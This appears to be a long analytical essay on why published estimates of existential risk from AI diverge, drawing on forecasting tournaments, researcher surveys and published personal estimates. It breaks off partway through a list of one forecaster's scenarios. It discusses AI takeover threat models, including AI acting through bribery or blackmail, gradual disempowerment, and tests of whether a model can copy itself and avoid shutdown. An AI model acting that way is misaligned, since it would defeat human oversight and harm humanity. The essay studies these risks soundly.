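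The organisers chose nine superforecasters and two specialists as the *sceptics*. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. For the *concerned* group, the organisers chose 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, made forecasts, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

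The study's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this much more narrowly than Bostrom does, as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count, nor would an AI takeover that left a large population alive.

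The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast (2%) than the least worried concerned participant (2.4%). Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which lowers the answer to the study's question even if the person expects an equally bad future.

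The difficulty of killing everyone explains some of the sceptics' low figure for existential catastrophe, but very little of their disagreement with the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether sceptics expected AI to kill most people but to have difficulty reaching the last remote villages. They asked for the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median sceptic answered 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. Compared with the forecasts for existential catastrophe, the ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 32, but the gap grew from 20 percentage points to 31.

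### The forecasts outcome by outcome

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups about a list of mutually exclusive futures, six of them bad. The last question was how likely it was that any of the six would happen by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 | 0.5 |
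| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 800 | 12 |
| AI causes extinction though neither people nor AI intend it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 | 3 |
| AI, or people using it, more than halves the population without causing extinction | 5% | 1% | 5 | 4 |
| Very low well-being, mainly through misuse | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | −2 |
| Very low well-being, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% | 0.4 | −1.5 |
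| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |

*Medians from Rosenberg and colleagues, who calculated the ratios before rounding the percentages. The last column subtracts the sceptics' figure from that of the concerned.*

"Very low well-being" means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

The two groups disagree most, by far, about AI systems that set out to kill everyone, which the concerned give a 12% chance and the sceptics 0.02%. Reclassifying this outcome would not reduce the disagreement, because the concerned would still think it hundreds of times as likely as the sceptics do. Forecasters could avoid the disagreement only by leaving the outcome out of their estimates, for example by counting only misuse.

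If an estimate counted only misuse, the sceptics' figure could be higher than the concerned group's. The median sceptic thought misery caused by misuse, such as a global surveillance state, twice as likely as the median concerned participant did. Adding the two rows that involve only misuse gives about 4% for the sceptics and 2.5% for the concerned. This reversal is much less certain than the disagreement over extinction, because the concerned group's median of 2% for misery was within the middle half of the sceptics' answers.

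The chance that extinction comes first could explain very little of why the concerned give a lower figure for misery than the sceptics. Their three figures for extinction add up to 15.5%, which leaves 84.5% of futures without it. Their 2% chance of misery overall is about 2.4% of those futures, still well below the sceptics' 4%.

The concerned also gave the best outcome a higher chance: 38%, compared with 13.5% from the sceptics, that powerful AI would be in use and life in the median country would rate above 8 out of 10. The sceptics gave higher chances to a middling life with AI (25.5% against 10%) and to powerful AI that hardly anyone deploys (about 20% against 4%). So the groups differ only partly in how pessimistic they are, as the concerned also expect AI to change the world more, for better or worse.

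### Why the ratio shrinks while the gap grows

On the main question, the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 170, or 20 percentage points. Including all six bad outcomes reduces the factor to 4.6 but widens the gap to 27 points. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to disappear when it is measured as a ratio, even though the gap in percentage points grows by a third.

In the table, the three extinction rows add up to 15.5% for the concerned and 0.06% for the sceptics, a ratio of about 260. The other three rows add up to 8% and 7.5%. Adding these nearly equal amounts cuts the ratio to about 3, because the sceptics' extinction figure is so small, but hardly changes the difference, which stays at about 16 points. The groups still disagree about extinction, but the totals also include outcomes on which their figures were already close.

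These sums are only a rough guide, because the medians for individual catastrophes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each give 30% to a different catastrophe and 0% to the other two. The median for each catastrophe is then 0%, but the median total is 30%. In the survey, the sceptics' six medians add up to almost exactly their median total of 7.6%. The medians of the concerned add up to 23.5%, far below their median total of 35%. Part of the growth in the gap from 20 to 27 points may therefore come from using medians. With either calculation, however, the wider definition does not reduce the gap.

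The ratio between the groups' estimates roughly indicates how strong new evidence would have to be to persuade a sceptic, and moving from 0.02% to 12% would take very strong evidence. The gap in percentage points is a better guide to how differently the groups expect the century to turn out. Estimates of 0.001% and 0.1% differ a hundredfold but are only about a tenth of a percentage point apart, whereas one group's 35% and the other's 7.6% are more than 27 percentage points apart.

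### What a thousand years changes

Extending the period brought the sceptics and the concerned much closer together than widening the outcome did. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when the first of the six bad outcomes might occur, if any did.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

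*Medians from Rosenberg and colleagues.*

The last row implies that the concerned put the chance of at least one bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, so the remaining gap could be between almost nothing and ten points, depending on the calculation. The concerned expected nearly all the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries.

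The sceptics are more worried than the concerned about the century after 2100. The chance of reaching 2100 without a bad outcome is 65% by the concerned group's figures and 92% by the sceptics'. If that happens, the chance of a bad outcome in the following century is about 5% by the concerned group's figures and about 13% by the sceptics'. The concerned seem to think that people who survive the arrival of superhuman AI will be fairly safe afterwards, while the sceptics expect the dangerous period to come later or last longer.

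The groups also differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, and three sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not consider this a bad outcome, so the dates are not forecasts of when a catastrophe will happen.

A survey taken after the tournament shows a similar but weaker effect. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' median was 6% for extinction by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the superforecasters' was 1% and 3%. Extending the horizon by a century therefore reduced the ratio between the medians from 6 to just over 2, and the gap from five percentage points to four.

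The two groups may fear different things even though their totals over a thousand years are similar. For the years after 2100, Rosenberg and colleagues asked only about the six bad outcomes combined. In the forecasts to 2100, extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's summed medians but less than 1% of the sceptics'. If the sceptics' later forecasts have a similar mix to their forecasts to 2100, the two groups resemble Bruno and Clara in the first example, who reported the same total but expected different catastrophes.

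The wider cluster also includes futures that most definitions would not count as existential catastrophes, since the misery need not be permanent. This detail is easily lost in summaries. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years, which a reader could easily mistake for a 30% chance of extinction.

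### Takeovers that leave people alive

Some people on the concerned side also had trouble with the definition. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the team's online summary of the study, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse after a typical takeover, and thought it would more likely grow enormously while the AI systems kept some people alive.

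In one of Greenblatt's scenarios, AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully, respect ordinary property and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power without killing anyone. He counts this as an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost control of its long-run future. Survey respondents could count it as a good outcome if people lived comfortably. The survey therefore cannot show how much the groups disagree about takeover or milder forms of gradual disempowerment.

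Josh Rosenberg replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether a permanent dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential had occurred. Advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. This seems largely right for the 11 concerned participants, whose median was 20% even under the narrow definition. But someone who shared Greenblatt's view and put the probability of a takeover at 40% would have answered only about 10%.

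Nobody knows whether a good question about takeover would have narrowed or widened the gap. The gap might have narrowed if sceptics gave low estimates only because they thought people would survive. Widening seems more likely, since the concerned expected AI to displace humans four centuries earlier than the sceptics did.

### The disagreement about AI itself

The gap came from disagreement about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, not about whether it would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

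Many sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as with self-driving cars, and that an AI system would need capable robots to gain power over the physical world. They expected companies to adopt the technology slowly and society to notice dangers in time to deal with them. The concerned replied that AI systems would speed up AI research, and that a system without robots could act through computers or get people to act for it, by bribery or blackmail if necessary. They also thought it much more likely than the sceptics did that a capable system would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone, or to accept everyone's death as a side effect.

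Events in the next few years may do little to close the gap, which suggests that it does not come mainly from such expectations. The team and the participants considered about 250 possible questions that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5. Most of that change would come from the concerned becoming less worried if testers found nothing, rather than from sceptics becoming more worried if they found something.

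Some of the remaining difference concerns what counts as good evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned started from the extinction of large mammals after humans reached their continents. Ted Sanders, one of the two specialists among the sceptics, suggested in the online discussion that the difference in method might follow from the positions themselves, since people can argue for continuity by pointing to the past but have to explain how a break with it would happen.

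The disagreement between sceptics and the concerned is substantive by the test Chalmers recommends. The survey replaced the words "existential catastrophe" with a list of events, and the two groups still gave very different estimates for the events that would kill everyone.

### How far the 2023 figures can be trusted

The size of the gap is weak evidence of how far people disagree in general, because the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. Alex Lawsen, a participant, made this point when another commenter took the sceptics' unchanged views as a bad sign for the concerned group's arguments. He wrote that failing to persuade superforecasters picked for their low estimates is very different evidence from failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. How the gap changes between outcomes is more informative, because the same people answered every question. But with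 11 people on each side, one or two different answers could noticeably move a median. The team also discarded one sceptic's answers about well-being because of a wording error.

The largest ratios are especially sensitive to small changes in the sceptics' estimates. The table's rounded figures of 12% and 0.02% give a ratio of 600, but the published ratio is 800, so the sceptics' median before rounding must have been about 0.015%. That difference of 0.005 percentage points changes the ratio by 200. People have little experience of judging probabilities this small, and nobody can yet check whether these estimates are accurate.

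The rows do not match the categories of misalignment, misuse and structural risk either. The row for a halved population combines people who use AI as a weapon with AI systems that act on their own. The row for unintended extinction includes infrastructure failures and profit-seeking systems that make the planet uninhabitable, and the last row on well-being includes "decentralized effects on society" along with misalignment and accidents. The survey therefore gives no separate figure for structural risk. It also misses many seizures of power, because a dictator who kept life bearable would cause none of the six outcomes.

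### What has changed since 2023

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the collaboration in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis*, but the forecasts date from the weeks after GPT-4's release. AI has since advanced faster than many of the sceptics assumed. One had argued that larger versions of existing models would not be enough without new concepts. In interviews, two said they expected only limited gains from training on text.

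Some of the tournament's forecasts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave this result a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%.

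This weakens the sceptical arguments that depend on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from bioweapons to green hydrogen, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-run risk.

Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of both groups. In April and May 2026, each group's median was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts had.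 The panel's superforecasters are not the 11 sceptics of 2023, so we can't tell from this how those sceptics would answer today.

Earlier dates for superhuman AI could still narrow a gap like the one in 2023. One sceptic said on a call that he would see the risk very differently over the next few centuries, because superhuman AI would take a long time to build, to become misaligned and then to kill everyone. If such systems arrive decades sooner, someone with this view should move some of the risk they place after 2100 into this century, even if their definition of catastrophe stays the same. Sceptics who doubt that AI systems would want to kill everyone have less reason to change their figures.

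In the next round of the panel, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. So the assumed speed of progress can change an estimate fivefold even when the outcome and the final year stay the same. For a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters, who have the reputation for scepticism, had also given the higher figure for a less extreme outcome in 2023, when the question was about very low well-being.

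The panel also disagreed about which disasters to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave lower shares considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

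A sceptic in the 2023 study, under the alias Blake, estimated a 1.5% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity. The study counted any disaster that would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022, and Blake could think of hardly any disaster that large, other than an asteroid strike, that wouldn't involve AI. Blake's estimate is therefore already based on a very broad view of what AI causes, yet it is only about a twentieth of the concerned group's 32%.

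## What surveys of researchers show about the wording of the question

The forecasters in the 2023 study spent weeks on their answers and worked from written definitions, while researchers answering a survey may think about the same question for a minute. If their estimates stay the same or rise when a question covers fewer causes, a survey figure is a poor measure of the category in the question. Surveys that vary the wording make it possible to check this.

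### Three versions of the extinction question

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025. Almost every respondent answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause specified, and one added a deadline.

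| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

*2023 results from Grace and colleagues.*

The second row looks impossible, because a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The general question covers extinction from any AI advances, whether through loss of control or another route, such as a pandemic that terrorists design with AI. Subtracting the medians to estimate the risk from all the other routes gives minus 5%.

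The smaller 2022 survey had produced the same medians, with 149 people answering one question and 162 the other. Katja Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the result weird and suggested that it arose because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

### How a few answers can double a median

Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but they still differ a little by chance. Many people give round numbers, such as exactly 5% or 10%, so a few different answers can move the median, or middle answer, from one round number to the next.

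In the group asked the general question, 47% answered 10% or more, and the median answer was 5%. In the group asked about control, 51% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%. A difference of about four percentage points in that share therefore doubled the median. If ten of the 661 people in the second group had said 5% instead of 10%, its median would have dropped below 10%. The deadline had a larger effect on the share answering 10% or more, lowering it by six percentage points, but the median stayed at 5%.

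This explains the doubling, but probably not the whole difference. Means don't jump at a threshold in the same way, and the question about control also had the higher mean, by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. By a rough calculation from the published spread of answers, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 2023 one in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so the wording itself seems to have had some effect.

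One possible reason is that naming a way for things to go wrong makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Some respondents may also have taken "inability to control" to include failing to control what other people do with AI. Under either explanation, 10% would not measure the part of the risk that comes from misalignment.

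The answer format affected estimates more than the cause named in the question did. Nearly all respondents also answered a question that assumed machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, compared with 14% to 19% for the other three questions. One would expect higher figures, because this question assumes the technology will exist and covers extremely bad outcomes besides extinction. Perhaps people assign less probability to the worst outcome when they also have to assign probabilities to four others.

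Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind among college graduates. The graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such tiny numbers. Someone who meant one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

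Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. He argues that this framing promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. AI Impacts notes that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%.

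That is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, because a researcher who has barely considered the subject probably makes up a number on the spot, and such numbers are the most likely to depend on the question's wording.

Respondents can interpret the outcome differently, as they can the cause. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction. People also interpreted similar wording differently in February 2026, when 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did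 not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still shaped it. The median therefore combines answers that differ in the same ways as Grace's and Henry's in the earlier example.

### Dividing one catastrophe among its causes

Researchers can also estimate each cause's share of the risk directly. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom responded out of 135 invited. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

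Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned systems. In one, a single system quickly becomes superintelligent and takes over. The other two came from the halves of Christiano's essay, which describe a slow failure and a sudden one. The last two scenarios were war and misuse. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

Few respondents considered every cause about equally likely. About three quarters gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Strong and opposite opinions like these can still produce similar medians. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

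The three misalignment scenarios together had a median of 50%, although their separate medians add up to at most 37.5%. As in the 2023 forecasts, the medians don't add up, so the averages are a better guide. On average, the researchers assigned about half of the probability to misaligned AI, a quarter to war and misuse, and a quarter to "other". An estimate limited to misaligned takeover would leave out about half of the risk they saw. Many of the "other" scenarios had never appeared in print.

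The survey defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, to include any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This covered even a future in which humanity survived but never fulfilled its potential because it didn't use AI well enough. One reader pointed out that the definition would also cover a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Another complained that the question mixed the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little.

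The organisers replied that they had meant to include disasters that better AI could have stopped, but should have said so more clearly. They didn't know whether respondents had read the definition that way. They guessed that most had not thought of it, though one comment suggested that it had affected some answers. So two respondents who gave the same share to misuse may have been dividing different totals, only one of which included all such disasters.

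### Two causes and one group of respondents

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. One gave the cause as too little technical research on AI safety, and the other as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended, which is close to misalignment.

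The median answer was 20% for the question about too little research and 30% for the question about systems that don't do what people intended. Because the same people answered both questions, chance differences between groups can't explain this gap. Several respondents explained why their two answers differed. One answered 20% and 50% because safety also depends on how people deploy AI, which technical research doesn't cover. Another answered 73% and 70% because some AI problems other than alignment also have technical solutions.

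Respondents didn't all draw the boundary in the same place. One gave 50% for systems that don't do what people intended, because the literal wording seemed to include futures in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to achieve the best outcomes. On a narrower reading, this person would have said about 15%. That difference of about 35 percentage points is larger than the difference between the typical respondent's answers to the two questions.

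"Drastically less" was also vague. In the online discussion, Bensinger said he would count losing a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while others understood the term to mean losing most of it.

Estimates in the two 2021 surveys were also higher for the narrower question, though the difference in scope should have made them lower. Clarke and his colleagues asked for the total probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at any time, from any cause, including misuse. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For Bensinger's question, which covered only misaligned systems, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

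Part of the gap arose because a larger share of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, whose staff were far more pessimistic than the rest. Of those who gave an affiliation, 5 of 27 in his survey worked there, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. Without MIRI staff and the people who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's mean falls to about 28%, fairly close to the other survey's 23%, though the median is still 26%.

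The answer format may account for some of the remaining difference. Clarke and his colleagues offered a list of percentages that began at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger, who let people type any number, suspected that such a list makes low answers look normal. He added that his respondents may have known he was a pessimist and adjusted their answers. Nobody has tested how much each of these factors mattered.

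### Naming a worry and estimating a probability

A survey by University College London seems to contradict all these figures. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, giving each up to three labels. Only about 3% of answers expressed worry about existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (11%), followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

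O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They criticise the AI Impacts survey for assuming that researchers can predict the future, and for reducing their varied concerns to a probability. O'Donovan and colleagues' own open question reveals more of that variety, but it can't measure how likely researchers think extinction is.

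Suppose Karen sees a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will fill the internet with misinformation. She might well name misinformation as her main worry, because it is already happening. She would then belong to the 97% in the London survey, and also to the half of AI Impacts' respondents who put extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more. Leo puts the chance of extinction at only 0.1%, but he worries about it most because he thinks it would be so much worse than anything else. He would be among the 3%, although his estimate is a fiftieth of Karen's.

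A person's main worry depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come and perhaps whether the person can do anything about it. Naming only one worry also leaves out whatever came second. When Grace and colleagues had people rate 11 scenarios separately, more than 30% rated each one a substantial or extreme concern, including two about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. The share was 86% for false information and 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Grace and colleagues note that these ratings also mix likelihood with severity.

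The 3% figure also depends on how the London team drew its categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, since some answers may have carried more than one label. Even 8.4% is a small minority, but it is more than twice the headline figure.

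The line between misuse and malicious use was even less clear. One respondent, whose answer was listed under "misuse", warned that AI could end up "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. Karanam writes that respondents seldom described who would misuse AI or how, so even a careful reader could not always tell what they meant.

The two surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the researchers it contacted. The London team invited 99,516 authors and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. Low response rates could have biased both surveys, but the difference between 3% and 5% can be explained without that bias, because the 3% is a share of answers and the 5% is a probability.

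### Surveys since 2025 that separate causes

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to get separate probabilities for different AI risks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

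"Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Both are far from extinction, and $100 billion is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The figures also can't be added, since eighteen risks of more than 10% each would come to over 180%. If each risk were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The list therefore shows that experts take misuse, concentrated power and structural harm seriously, but not how large they think the total risk is.

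Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later put the general version of the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models. The study also had them choose the most likely primary cause from the four categories of Hendrycks and colleagues. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. Rogue AI made up 88% of the answers about cause and the AI race 10%, with almost none for malicious use.

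The agreement is weak evidence about the risk itself. Kauk thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Making the models choose one cause also exaggerates the lead of the top answer. A model that gave rogue AI 40% of the risk and each of the other three causes 20% would name rogue AI every time, even though it attributed most of the risk to the others.

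## Published personal estimates compared outcome by outcome

Well-known people's estimates of AI risk usually circulate as single numbers. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who described the slow failure discussed earlier, published separate probabilities for several outcomes. He did so because he had seen people misinterpret a few numbers he quoted on a podcast.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
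|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that people build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other ways |

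*Christiano's figures. "Powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.*

The first two totals overlap because a takeover that kills most people counts toward both. The chance of a takeover, mass death or both is therefore 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. The other 15% covers things like a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

Christiano thinks it 80% likely that most people will survive the first ten years of powerful AI, but he also sees nearly even odds of a ruined future. A journalist could present him as a moderate optimist or a pessimist by accurately quoting only one of these estimates.

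Sources gave different figures for his view that year. One list from March 2023 put his estimate at 10% to 20%, and a headline in *The Independent* in early May gave a 50% chance of doom. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an early draft last edited in December 2023, listed 10% as his most recent estimate. But that figure dated from 2019 and measured how much worse the future is in expectation because people fail to align AI. A 10% chance of losing all of the future's value would produce that figure, as would a 20% chance of losing half of it.

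Christiano warned that his numbers had only half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that. The ten years in his questions begin whenever powerful AI arrives. By "most humans" he meant more than half, and he admitted that he had treated most humans dying as roughly the same as extinction when adding up the 46%.

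His figures also assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. In the comments he put the chance of a takeover by systems that people build at about 50%, rather than 15%, if nobody tried to avoid it. Other people's estimates depend on similar assumptions. In the AI Impacts list, the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave puts the chance of significant harm at 10% to 20% with the best safety efforts, 30% to 40% with middling ones and 60% to 70% with none. Ord's 10% becomes 20% if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century.

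One reader put the chance of disaster without radical social change above 95%, and Christiano, whose own estimate was 50%, saw this as a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% assumed countermeasures that turned out to be insufficient. Under that assumption, disaster is almost certain by definition, so the two disagreed less than the gap between their estimates suggests.

### Two readers compare their own figures

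Another reader asked Christiano for a short name for the 46%. The reader had been calling it "AI x-risk" but noticed that Christiano might not accept that name, because he did not attribute all of these catastrophes to AI. For example, if AI sped up history and a war then killed everyone, he would not call those deaths "from AI".

The reader's own figure for the same outcome was 80% to 90%. The reader had assumed that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and now concluded that they were not as far apart as they had seemed. If the reader had assumed exactly 20%, the apparent gap was 60 to 70 percentage points and the actual gap is 34 to 44. About two fifths of the apparent gap therefore came from comparing different outcomes. The reader gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the remaining gap concerns takeover or something else.

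A different reply makes that comparison possible. Its author set aside 33% for futures that would fit none of the usual categories, then assigned a tenth of the remaining 67% to catastrophic misuse, leaving about 60%. The author thought it somewhat more likely that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world than the reverse, so split this 60% into 36% for a good outcome and 24% for takeover.

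The two estimates of takeover are almost the same, at 22% for Christiano and 24% for the other author. But Christiano gives 24% to catastrophes without a takeover, the sum of his 9% and 15%, while the other author gives them about 7%, on the grounds that the world is very robust and derailing it would take active effort. The size of this difference is uncertain because the other author left a third of futures uncategorised. If slightly less than half of those turned out badly, the two totals would be equal.

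Christiano then wrote that takeover was a real possibility, that a great deal would happen within ten years of powerful AI, and that the world was reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures. The other author agreed with all of this, even though their estimates differed threefold. Either the verbal summary was too vague to reveal a real disagreement, or the numbers were too rough for the difference to mean much. The other author seems to favour the second explanation, having already remarked that the similarity of their other figures mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

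### Other people who answered the same question

Joe Carlsmith's and Nate Soares's estimates are the clearest case of disagreement with no difference in scope. In 2021, Soares, of MIRI, used Carlsmith's six premises and got a 77% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, where Carlsmith had got 5%. Both considered the same kind of AI system, and neither included terrorism or coups by people with obedient AI, so differences in classification can't explain any of the 72-point gap.

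Other takeover estimates in the list vary almost as much. James Fodor gave 0.05% in 2020 for unaligned AI permanently dominating humanity. Buck Shlegeris gave 25% in 2023 for an AI coup, and Eli Lifland gave 35% in 2022 for a misaligned takeover this century. The questions differ, and a longer period would raise some of the answers. But all three concern AI systems seizing control, and small differences in wording could hardly explain why Lifland's estimate is 700 times Fodor's.

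Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, divided the century's possible outcomes into 13 scenarios. Five of them make up his AI risk:

- 13% for a rogue AI system that gains sole control of the world
- 7% for a future in which AI broadly shares human values but people cause an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds, meaning software that might have experiences
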